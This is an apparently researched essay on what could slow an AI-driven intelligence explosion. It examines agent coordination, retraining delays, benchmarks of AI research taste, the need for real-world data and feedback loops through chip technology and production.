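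To measure the limit, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as improving the training of NanoGPT. Researchers would record how progress changes with group size, and when additional agents begin to duplicate work or get in one another's way. They could then repeat the test with better coordination software to see how far the limit moves. Fixing the period separates the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find over time.

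The existing NanoGPT speedrun records could also provide some evidence. Separate agents could have found improvements at the same time only if those improvements work in any order, rather than building on earlier ones. But a run now takes less than two minutes, so the experiment would show how well agents coordinate, and much less about research that has to wait weeks for each result.

### Waiting for a new model to train

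A better training method can speed up the search for the next one only after the company has trained a new model with it, because the method does not make existing AI researchers any smarter. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) represents this delay with a setting called the R&D-model lag, which makes research at any moment depend on the AI model from a fixed number of months earlier.

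Training time would severely limit a fast takeoff if companies did not shorten their runs. If every training run lasted 100 days, only three could follow one another within a year, so a thousandfold gain in efficiency in that time would require a tenfold gain from each new model. But if the first run lasted 100 days and each later run took half as long as the one before, any number of them would fit into 200 days.

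In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated that, without retraining, AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled (an r of 1.25 when λ is 1). With retraining, the pace doubles only if training also takes half as long. A company can halve training time by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a more capable one with the same compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer.

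Retraining holds progress back more when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two. The calculation also assumes that the company can spread a smaller training job over the same number of chips. If the job's serial steps prevent this, retraining causes a longer delay.

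Davidson then built two spreadsheet models, one with retraining and one without. They begin when AI has just automated AI research and software efficiency is doubling roughly once a month, about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The retraining model splits the compute equally between finding better algorithms and continuing to train the AI, so that each improvement makes only the later part of the training more effective. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the equations, which stands for reaching some high but finite limit in reality:

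| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | No retraining | 100-day initial run | 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the initial run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. These delays are longer than the 20% estimate because, in the spreadsheets, full automation arrives while runs are still long. The 20% estimate is based on companies shortening their runs gradually as AI takes over research, so that runs are already short when automation is complete. Retraining would therefore delay the explosion more if automation came suddenly than if it came gradually.

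The table's first row is closest to Davidson's central estimate of five doublings. In that row, an explosion that would have taken eight months takes more than two years with a 100-day initial run. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs become shorter beforehand or companies find large gains that don't depend on retraining. He presents the work as a rough research note, and the results depend on an assumed rate of progress. Still, they show that the length of training runs could determine whether a takeoff counts as fast. Forecasters have begun to account for training time. The AI Futures Model, for example, added training runs in August 2026.

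Some improvements can take effect within days. A company can give its AI researchers better instructions or tools, make the existing model run on less compute, or fine-tune it on new material. Davidson thinks large gains of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff without the company training a new model from scratch. If the model needs less compute, the company can run more AI researchers on the same chips, but this helps only as long as it can coordinate them and run their experiments. Better instructions and fine-tuning can make each researcher more capable, but the spreadsheets contain no estimate of how far a company could improve a model in these ways before it had to train another.

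## Research taste, or choosing the right experiment

A company that can run only a limited number of experiments, in successive rounds, learns faster if it chooses better ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) treats research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results, as a multiplier on experimental compute. By its definition, a researcher who needs 20 hours on a chip to reach a given result has twice the taste of one who needs 40. The better researcher saves time as well as compute, because both use the same chip and run their experiments one after another.

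Taste could therefore be a way around a compute bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's model, it would have the same effect as x, the factor by which researchers can shrink a test. Like x, it would have to keep improving along with the AI for research effort to keep growing.

Choosing the right experiment involves proposing ideas, judging them and interpreting results. In optimizer research, proposing means thinking of a candidate such as Muon. Judging means deciding, before running anything, which of several candidates is worth the computing time. Interpreting means working out what a result shows, for example by recognizing that a new optimizer may have won only because nobody had tuned AdamW. A company can split these jobs between people and AI systems, and an AI system may be good at one and poor at another.

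### The best of T candidates

*Pseudocode for the model*, a planning document from the AI 2027 project, represents research taste as one number, T. The simulation contains 10,000 possible experiments. Each has a gain in algorithmic efficiency and a time for design, coding, running and analysis, both drawn from lognormal distributions, in which most values are modest and a few are very large. A research team looks at T experiments chosen at random and runs the one with the largest gain per unit of serial time, so a team with a T of 1 chooses at random. Every team has the same T, although the document notes that letting it vary could be important.

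The benefit of a larger T depends on how unequal the experiments are. Call an experiment's gain per unit of time its value, and let s be the standard deviation of the logarithm of value. The average value of the best of T candidates, divided by the average value of a random one, is:

gain = T × E[Φ(Z + s)^(T−1)]

Z is a random number from the standard bell curve, Φ(z) is the chance that such a number falls below z, and E means the average over Z.

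| s | 90th-percentile experiment compared with the median | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.6 times | 1.5 | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 13 times | 1.8 | 6.7 | 32 |

Picking the best of 100 experiments adds less than a third to the value of a random pick if all are about equally good, but is worth as much as 32 random picks if a few are far better than the rest. The gain cannot exceed a factor of T, the number of candidates, because the best experiment cannot be worth more than all T together. Except where values are very unequal, the gain also grows much more slowly than T. With s at 0.5, choosing from 100 candidates instead of 10 makes the chosen experiment only 1.6 times as good.

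The model assumes that a team ranks its candidates without error. Suppose instead that its predictions have a correlation of ρ with the logarithm of the true value. If the predictions and the logarithm both follow a bell curve, the team gains exactly as much as it would from perfect ranking with a spread of ρ × s. With s at 2 and ρ at 0.5, the best of 100 is worth 8.2 random experiments, instead of the 32 it is worth with perfect ranking. With ρ at zero, adding candidates doesn't help. AI systems can produce thousands of proposals at little cost, but how much these help depends on how accurately they are ranked.

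The candidates also have to differ from one another. If a hundred copies of a model all suggest the same five experiments, T is 5. In *rTaste*, for example, Kanke (2026) asked AI agents to propose experiments based on a recent paper about faster text generation. Four leading models each tried once alone and once as a team of copies, and all eight attempts began with the same check of an argument in the paper's appendix.

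### How researchers acquire taste

Sourbut holds that taste is specific to a field. General habits such as open-mindedness carry over, but experts who change fields usually have little to contribute until they know the new one well. People learn taste mainly by doing research and seeing the results, since papers and conversations convey only part of the experience. Taste also goes out of date, and can do so quickly in a field that moves as fast as AI.

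If Sourbut is right, researchers who can run few experiments are slow to learn which ones are worth running, so a shortage of chips would hold back their taste as well as their testing. The problem is worst for large decisions. A researcher may find out within an hour whether a bug fix worked, but may need a year to learn whether a project was a good choice.

AI systems might shorten this apprenticeship. They could study the research logs a company already has, or interviews with its experts. Copies could pool their observations to build up more experience than any person could in a lifetime, and they might learn more than people do from each observation. They could also make up for weak taste by thinking for a very long time about each choice, though Sourbut expects steeply diminishing returns from this.

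The evidence on logs is encouraging. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, collected 502 "decision forks" from logs of AI agents doing software engineering and AI research. At each fork, either two attempts at the same task went in different directions and one did better, or an agent took a direction that failed and then found one that worked. The model being tested reads the log up to the fork and picks one of the two directions. It answers twice, with the order of the options swapped the second time, and gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

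The team then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the software forks. One copy of the model was given the better direction and wrote out its reasoning, and another copy was trained to produce the same reasoning without being given the answer. On forks from tasks it had not trained on, the model's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. With its advice, an agent's success rate on 41 such tasks rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. The second result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the forks came from earlier attempts at those same tasks. The adviser therefore had information about where the important decisions lay, which a researcher with a new problem does not have.

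Published papers are another source of experience. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) matched 720,341 pairs of papers by field and date, and trained models to predict from titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much more general model. On papers published in 2025, after the training data ended, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. The training was therefore still useful a year later, which is weak evidence against the idea that taste goes out of date quickly. The team also used the trained model to train a second model to propose follow-up ideas, and the second model's ideas won more comparisons than those it had produced before training.

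But citations partly measure popularity, and an abstract usually reports how well the method worked, which a person choosing an experiment doesn't yet know. TastyBench, a small benchmark from December 2025, removed most of that information. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning by how fast they gathered citations, then gave language models only a summary of each paper's core idea. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all predicted the ranking poorly. When Gemini was given the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one. Models trained on citations may therefore have learned partly to recognise success after the fact. The comparison is imperfect, because the models in TastyBench hadn't been trained for the task.

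Results conflict on whether longer deliberation helps. Pan and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lowered its accuracy on the forks by 0.2 percentage points. Jaffe and Sherburn, who let models direct real experiments, found that Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from about 0.6 at low effort to 1.3 at maximum effort. They also tested a version that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current run had finished. This seemed to reduce the compute needed by a further factor of 1.38, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

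The difference probably comes from what the models could do while they thought. At a fork, a model can only reason about the record it is given. Fourteen models averaged 62.3% when the record already contained a decisive fact, but 21.0% when the deciding evidence appeared only after much more work. Jaffe and Sherburn forced a model to keep thinking, which helped it find and use existing information. It searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions before each result, and set conditions for abandoning a run.

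### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested the research taste of various Claude models on its own researchers' work. Its staff looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude had investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. They picked out 129 moments at which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Given the work up to that moment, the models suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

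The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. These scores show improvement between models, since both were tested on the same moments. They don't show that Opus 4.5 matched the researchers, because the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that scores 64% on weak moments and 20% on strong ones would be preferred more than half the time overall only if weak moments made up more than two thirds of the total.

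A single step is also a narrow measure of research taste. *TasteVal*, published in October 2026 by P-Zero Research, measures a series of choices. It has eight research problems, such as training language models from scratch or making a model resist harmful prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret, but they published one they had decided not to use. The task is to select the best 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion, drawn from unfiltered web text in nine languages. The score is the prediction error of a small model trained on the selection.

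The AI under test describes an experiment in words, and a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result, so the test doesn't measure the first AI's coding skill. Each attempt may use one H100 chip for 40 hours, spread over at most 120 hours. The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had the same computing limits and the same AI coder, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

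| Researcher | Multiplier on compute | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best human expert | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

(A final result of 0 equals a deliberately weak solution, and 1 equals the best expert's.)

Opus 5.5 reached a given score with less than half the compute the best expert needed. The 95% interval for this compute multiplier, the expert's compute divided by the model's, runs from 1.15 to 4.37. It is wide mainly because the multiplier differs greatly between problems. The model's average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

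The final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ because progress on each problem slows towards the end of the 40 hours, so a model can match the expert's result in half the time and still finish only slightly ahead. A company benefits fully from this speed only if it has another worthwhile problem to move on to.

These problems are also tidier than real research, because each has a fast, reliable score and runs on a single chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so that the models had to invent their own measure of progress, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts did not attempt the harder version, so their results might have fallen too.

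The records of the attempts show where people still had an advantage. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely gave up on an idea halfway through.

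None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did some 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts. The models tuned known methods, combined them or, less often, modified them. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned one and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for inventing a method to be worthwhile. The result therefore doesn't show that AI lacks originality that people have. The rapid growth of the multiplier also doesn't show that AI is getting more original.

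### Judging proposals

Researchers also have to judge proposals for work that has no score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them, with four rating each proposal. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings.

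The experts' first preferences matched 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for ratings a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. The final benchmark keeps only 92 pairs of proposals for which the confident rater saw a large difference in quality. Other experts agreed with those verdicts about 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 did 60% of the time, while nearly all the other models scored within the range of chance.

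Baig and colleagues traced part of the models' weakness to giving too much weight to how directly each proposal answered its question, even though they were instructed not to. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, where this tendency mattered less. Its overall accuracy also rose with more deliberation, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

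Recordings of the discussions show why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Experiments could in principle settle the disagreements about facts, but not those about weighting. A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* thought neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark can't show whether the experts were right.

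Kanke's study compares models' choices of experiments with the outcomes. He gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. Working alone or as a team, each model proposed five small experiments per paper, forecast the results and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three language models assessed the results.

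The assessors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable of the five more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the one the model had written down first. One explanation is that the models do most of their judging while they propose experiments, so the best idea tends to come first and ranking them afterwards adds little. In that case, asking for more candidates would nominally raise T without improving the choice much. The assessors were AI models, and two of them were among the six being tested, so they may misjudge value in the same ways as the models they assessed.

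### Choosing the problem

Most of these tests give the AI a problem or a set of proposals. Kanke's agents could instead take a paper in any direction, but they mostly stayed close to it. About 66% of their experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. In 44% of cases the experiment also appeared on a list of obvious follow-ups that models had written after reading the paper.

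*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) comes closer to testing the choice of a problem. It compares the directions that eight models would pursue next with those recommended in existing papers. The models often preferred a different direction, and in many cases they did so whatever the order of the options. This shows that the models have preferences of their own, but not whether those are better or worse than the researchers', because nobody has pursued both directions and compared the results.

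AI companies still seem to have people choose which experiments to run. Kanke cites a METR assessment of AI agents inside four leading companies, which found no sign that any of them lets agents decide its research agenda or budget. Anthropic says Claude still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals.

How much the choice of problem matters depends on how unequal problems are. If s is 2 for problems and 0.5 for experiments within a problem, choosing the best of ten problems multiplies progress by 6.7, while choosing the best of ten experiments only doubles it. Nobody has measured s for either. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while ideas such as the Transformer come years apart. On that view, s is small for problems, and AI can do most of the work without choosing problems well.

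The history of algorithms offers some evidence against this. Gundlach and colleagues found that the switch to Transformers and the corrected scaling law account for most of the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, so a few choices of what to work on apparently contributed far more than all the rest. But researchers corrected the scaling law by redoing a known kind of experiment more carefully, which is closer to what AI systems already do well.

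People could go on choosing the problems while AI does everything else. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5% and takes as long as it does now, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 20-fold, even if all other steps become instant. A larger speed-up would require AI that chooses problems well. Anthropic suspects that AI may lack taste only for a time, as happened with explaining jokes. But the training methods that worked on decision forks and citations needed hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of examples with known outcomes. A company makes only a few large bets on research directions each year and may wait years to learn which were right.

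## Experiments that need the physical world or real users

The time it takes to test an idea depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow and a company has to wait for its customers to decide. AI research is closer to mathematics, because most of its experiments run on computers. AI could therefore become very good at AI research and still improve slowly at work that has to be tested in laboratories, factories or markets.

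### Mathematics and biology

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to finish it. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

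If an AI system proposes a thousand proofs and 999 contain a mistake, a proof checker can reject the bad ones, and the only loss is computing time. The checker's result is also final, whereas a test on a small language model is only a rough guide to a large one. Developers can use the checker in training by rewarding a model for each proof that passes, but they need some other way to decide which theorems are worth proving.

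In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. That was about 20,000 hours of work, roughly ten years' worth for one person. But as of early October nobody knew what the system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Its resemblance to known systems can suggest a function, but to confirm it someone has to make the enzymes and observe what they do, and adding more agents would not speed up that chemistry.

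Credit for the discovery is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the 21 hours do not include some of the thinking that made the search succeed.

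Many scientists now have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The team, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, concluded that as the earlier stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, likewise treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

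Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses 207,000 research sessions to estimate how much AI could speed up different fields. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that AI could eventually raise scientific output up to 16-fold. With current technology, the gain is about twofold in computational fields, and laboratory work limits progress in biology and chemistry. Under Amdahl's law, a 16-fold gain requires AI to speed up all but about 6% of the work.

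Scientists use AI mainly for tasks outside the laboratory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. In an accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who sign up for an AI service are likely to be optimistic about it.

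Science can speed up even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 hypotheses a year and 5% of all hypotheses are true. If it picks them at random, it confirms two or three. If AI then supplies 600 hypotheses and a filter that correctly classifies 80% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones, about 138 pass. Of these, 17% are true, so 50 tests confirm eight or nine. The backlog has grown by hundreds, but the same amount of laboratory work produces more than three times as many discoveries. A perfect filter would raise the total to 30, the number of true hypotheses among the 600. With a larger supply of hypotheses, the laboratory could still make at most 50 discoveries a year, because it can run only 50 tests.

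AI can improve this filter. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes choosing candidates by their plausibility, their cost and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can compare hypotheses with far more past results than any person could, and so improve the design of the next experiment even where physical work limits the speed of research. Simulation can also replace some tests, though the language models that Sehwag and colleagues tested on the natural sciences could not identify which of their predictions were reliable.

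### The argument from practice

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not quickly produce an AI that outperforms people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed accepts that AI systems might improve themselves rapidly inside a data centre, but expects them to get better at the tests available there without improving as much at curing diseases or running large companies.

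The argument starts from the uneven abilities of current AI, which can outscore law graduates on the bar exam but cannot practise law. Reed infers that models become good at what they have practised, rather than gaining one general ability that carries over to everything. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. The company says each environment takes an engineer about a week to build and is meant to fix one weakness observed in a leading model.

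Reed argues that companies don't have the material for such practice for most jobs. Programmers left behind enormous amounts of their actual work in the form of code, while other workers mostly left descriptions and advice. A model trained on articles about the card game Dominion learns to write convincing strategy advice, but the training doesn't reward it for winning. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

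Reed argues that better algorithms can't make up for data that doesn't exist, even if they learn from far less data, as many AI researchers hope. For example, he doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's army most. Current AI could assist a designer, but he expects the design to need advice from frontline soldiers and prototypes that crash.

Reed gives two reasons why simulation would not fill the gap. The first is that AI researchers could not tell whether their simulated practice was working. He cites evidence that maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test in which AI systems repair open-source software. The second, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that whether a product is good depends on the preferences of millions of people, who reveal them only when they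 choose. Reed suspects that no simulator, however intelligent, could produce this information before people make those choices.

An AI might instead be deployed with little practical knowledge and learn each job by doing it, as people do. Reed doubts that AI researchers could design such a learner without varied real problems on which to compare designs. He concludes that general superintelligence would require companies to deploy AI throughout the economy, or to recreate parts of the economy at great expense. He says his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

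### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* responds to arguments of this kind. It divides the future into three phases: AI catches up with people at AI research, a software intelligence explosion follows, and AI then learns the rest of the economy's jobs. It accepts that a lack of data could delay the first phase considerably, because AI has plenty of code to learn from but few examples of research taste.

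During an intelligence explosion, an AI company can observe the work it wants to automate, because that work happens inside the company. If its AI is bad at some part of research, the company can study the failures and build practice tasks. It also doesn't need an ever-growing amount of data, since software progress partly means learning more from the same data, and many experiments can share one dataset.

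Forethought still expects two slowdowns. Today, developers improve training data largely by drawing on human skill. They filter out bad text, pay experts to demonstrate tasks and turn existing software into exercises. Once AI surpasses the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes more thinking and compute.

The other slowdown is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Current models can work well with the Transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, answers and programs about it. A technique invented by AI would have no such material, so the AI may use it less skilfully than methods it learned from people. The AI could write the missing material itself, though this would take resources.

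Forethought argues that both slowdowns affect every stage about equally, so they delay an explosion without stopping its acceleration. Two successive advances that would have taken four months and one month might instead take six months and one and a half months. Forethought would be surprised if the slowdowns made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

This result depends on the delay shrinking along with everything else, so it doesn't hold if each advance needs real-world data that takes a fixed time to collect. In the table, each advance would take a quarter as long as the one before if it didn't have to wait for data.

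| Time for each advance | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data bottleneck | 4 months | 1 month | 0.25 months | 0.06 months |
| Every advance takes 50% longer | 6 months | 1.5 months | 0.38 months | 0.09 months |
| Every advance needs two months of data collection | 6 months | 3 months | 2.25 months | 2.06 months |

Forethought's assumption is reasonable for AI research, where AI can generate most of the data and faster AI generates it sooner. The bottom row is more realistic for work that depends on patients or customers.

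For the final phase, Forethought relies on the difference between a trained model and a learning algorithm. A neural network trained on chess is bad at Go, but DeepMind's learning algorithm AlphaZero mastered both. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for survival on the savannah, but people can also use it to learn string theory. Forethought therefore expects the intelligence explosion to produce an algorithm that learns new jobs from as little experience as a person needs. To check that it transfers, AI researchers could develop it on coding and mathematics, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as using accounting software or playing the online game World of Warcraft, and on a few real-world jobs.

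Collecting the experience could then be quick. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each one. Companies might refuse to share this data because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to offer very high prices for it, or to build AI that only the company supplying the data can use. Once one firm in an industry accepts, its competitors will find it hard to keep refusing. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

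It also describes how the deals could fail. Suppose three companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company captures $4 of that because it now controls something scarce. Each company would rather be the one that holds out, so an agreement that benefits everyone may collapse.

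### Where the two arguments conflict

Reed and Forethought agree that AI would need contact with the real world to learn most jobs. They disagree about how much contact it would need and whether a company could build a good enough learner before that contact began.

Reed claims that there is often no relevant data, but this shows less than he suggests. People also start new jobs with mostly descriptions and advice, and become competent after months or years of practice. An AI that learned as efficiently and pooled the experience of thousands of copies would still need practice in the real world, but it might not take long.

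Forethought's examples don't resolve Reed's doubt about designing that learner. AlphaZero could practise against itself millions of times without risk because chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner. Reed says most jobs don't allow this kind of practice. The Transformer worked for images only after researchers trained it on large numbers of images. Human learning is the best example of a general method, but it evolved through real experience over a very long time. The examples show that a learning algorithm can transfer to new fields, but AI researchers may not be able to tell from digital tests alone which one transfers best. The few real-world jobs in Forethought's plan would help.

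Recording a thousand workers for four months would provide 300 years of experience but no complete example of a project that takes a year. Recordings also show only what people have done and what resulted, so to surpass people at developing drugs, for example, AI would have to try things nobody has tried and wait for the results. Forethought's estimate of a year is for automating existing work, whereas Reed is mainly concerned with superhuman ability, so both could be right.

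A commenter on Forethought's article questioned whether the explosion could begin before AI learned as efficiently as people do. Research taste has to keep up with a constantly changing field, and a slow learner's taste would always be out of date. If so, the explosion may need the efficient learner that Forethought expects it to produce before it can start.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues represent this disagreement by splitting AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve AI algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so that loop can speed up even if broad capabilities hardly change.

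Whether broad capabilities speed up as well depends on how much they gain from each further improvement in algorithms. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and suppose for illustration that narrow capability equals A. Broad capability might follow either of these formulas:

without a data shortage: B = √A

with a data shortage: B = 10A / (A + 9)

| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Narrow capability | Broad, no data shortage | Broad, data shortage |
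|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 9.9 |

With no data shortage, a 1% gain in efficiency always adds about 0.5% to broad capability, so an explosion in AI research carries over to the rest of the economy in weaker form. With a shortage, the benefit of the same 1% gain falls from 0.9% to less than 0.01% as efficiency rises, and broad capability never exceeds 10 until someone collects more data. The shortage is hard to notice early on, because at an efficiency of 10 broad capability is higher with the shortage than without it.

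Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They expect the fastest progress where a computer can check the results, as in software, games and mathematics, and slow progress in messier fields. They acknowledge that this division is a simplification, because mathematics and software also have economic value and progress in them could spill over into other fields. For example, a system built to do well on AI research benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns efficiently from very little data after release. Forethought describes this route from AI research to all other fields. Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible, but suspect that automated researchers would be worst at making such breakthroughs.

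Deployment could also relieve the shortage. As more businesses use AI, they generate data that makes it more useful, which attracts more businesses. This loop passes through the wider economy, so it moves only as fast as people adopt new tools and see their results.

### Feedback loops through hardware

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion assume a fixed stock of chips. If the explosion stalls because experiments need more compute, AI could still help design and build more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves AI methods. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials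 and build and run the factories.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories: months; making enough new chips: many months | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | 80% | 10^5-fold |

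The possible gains are rough estimates of how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. The probabilities ignore regulation and other human obstacles. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops.

They expect AI to automate the hardware loops later. Chip researchers test their ideas in the physical world, so automatic feedback is harder to get than in software. Much of their knowledge also passes from experienced specialists to apprentices and never reaches an AI company's training data.

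The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns are higher. Historically, each doubling of cumulative inputs to hardware research produced roughly five doublings in the computing speed that a dollar buys, compared with a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of efficiency for software. However, the hardware inputs include equipment and physical tests, and Davidson and colleagues note that the return on thinking alone would be lower. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials don't run short, and any improvement in the robots pushes the return above 1.

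New chips would also ease the shortage of frontier-scale experiments. If the largest training run stays the same size, a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many tests near that size, even if extra thinking could not replace those tests. Software progress that had slowed could then speed up again with each new delivery of chips. Davidson and colleagues describe a similar "bumpy" scenario, in which software improves about a thousandfold, progress slows, and the hardware loops later drive further progress.

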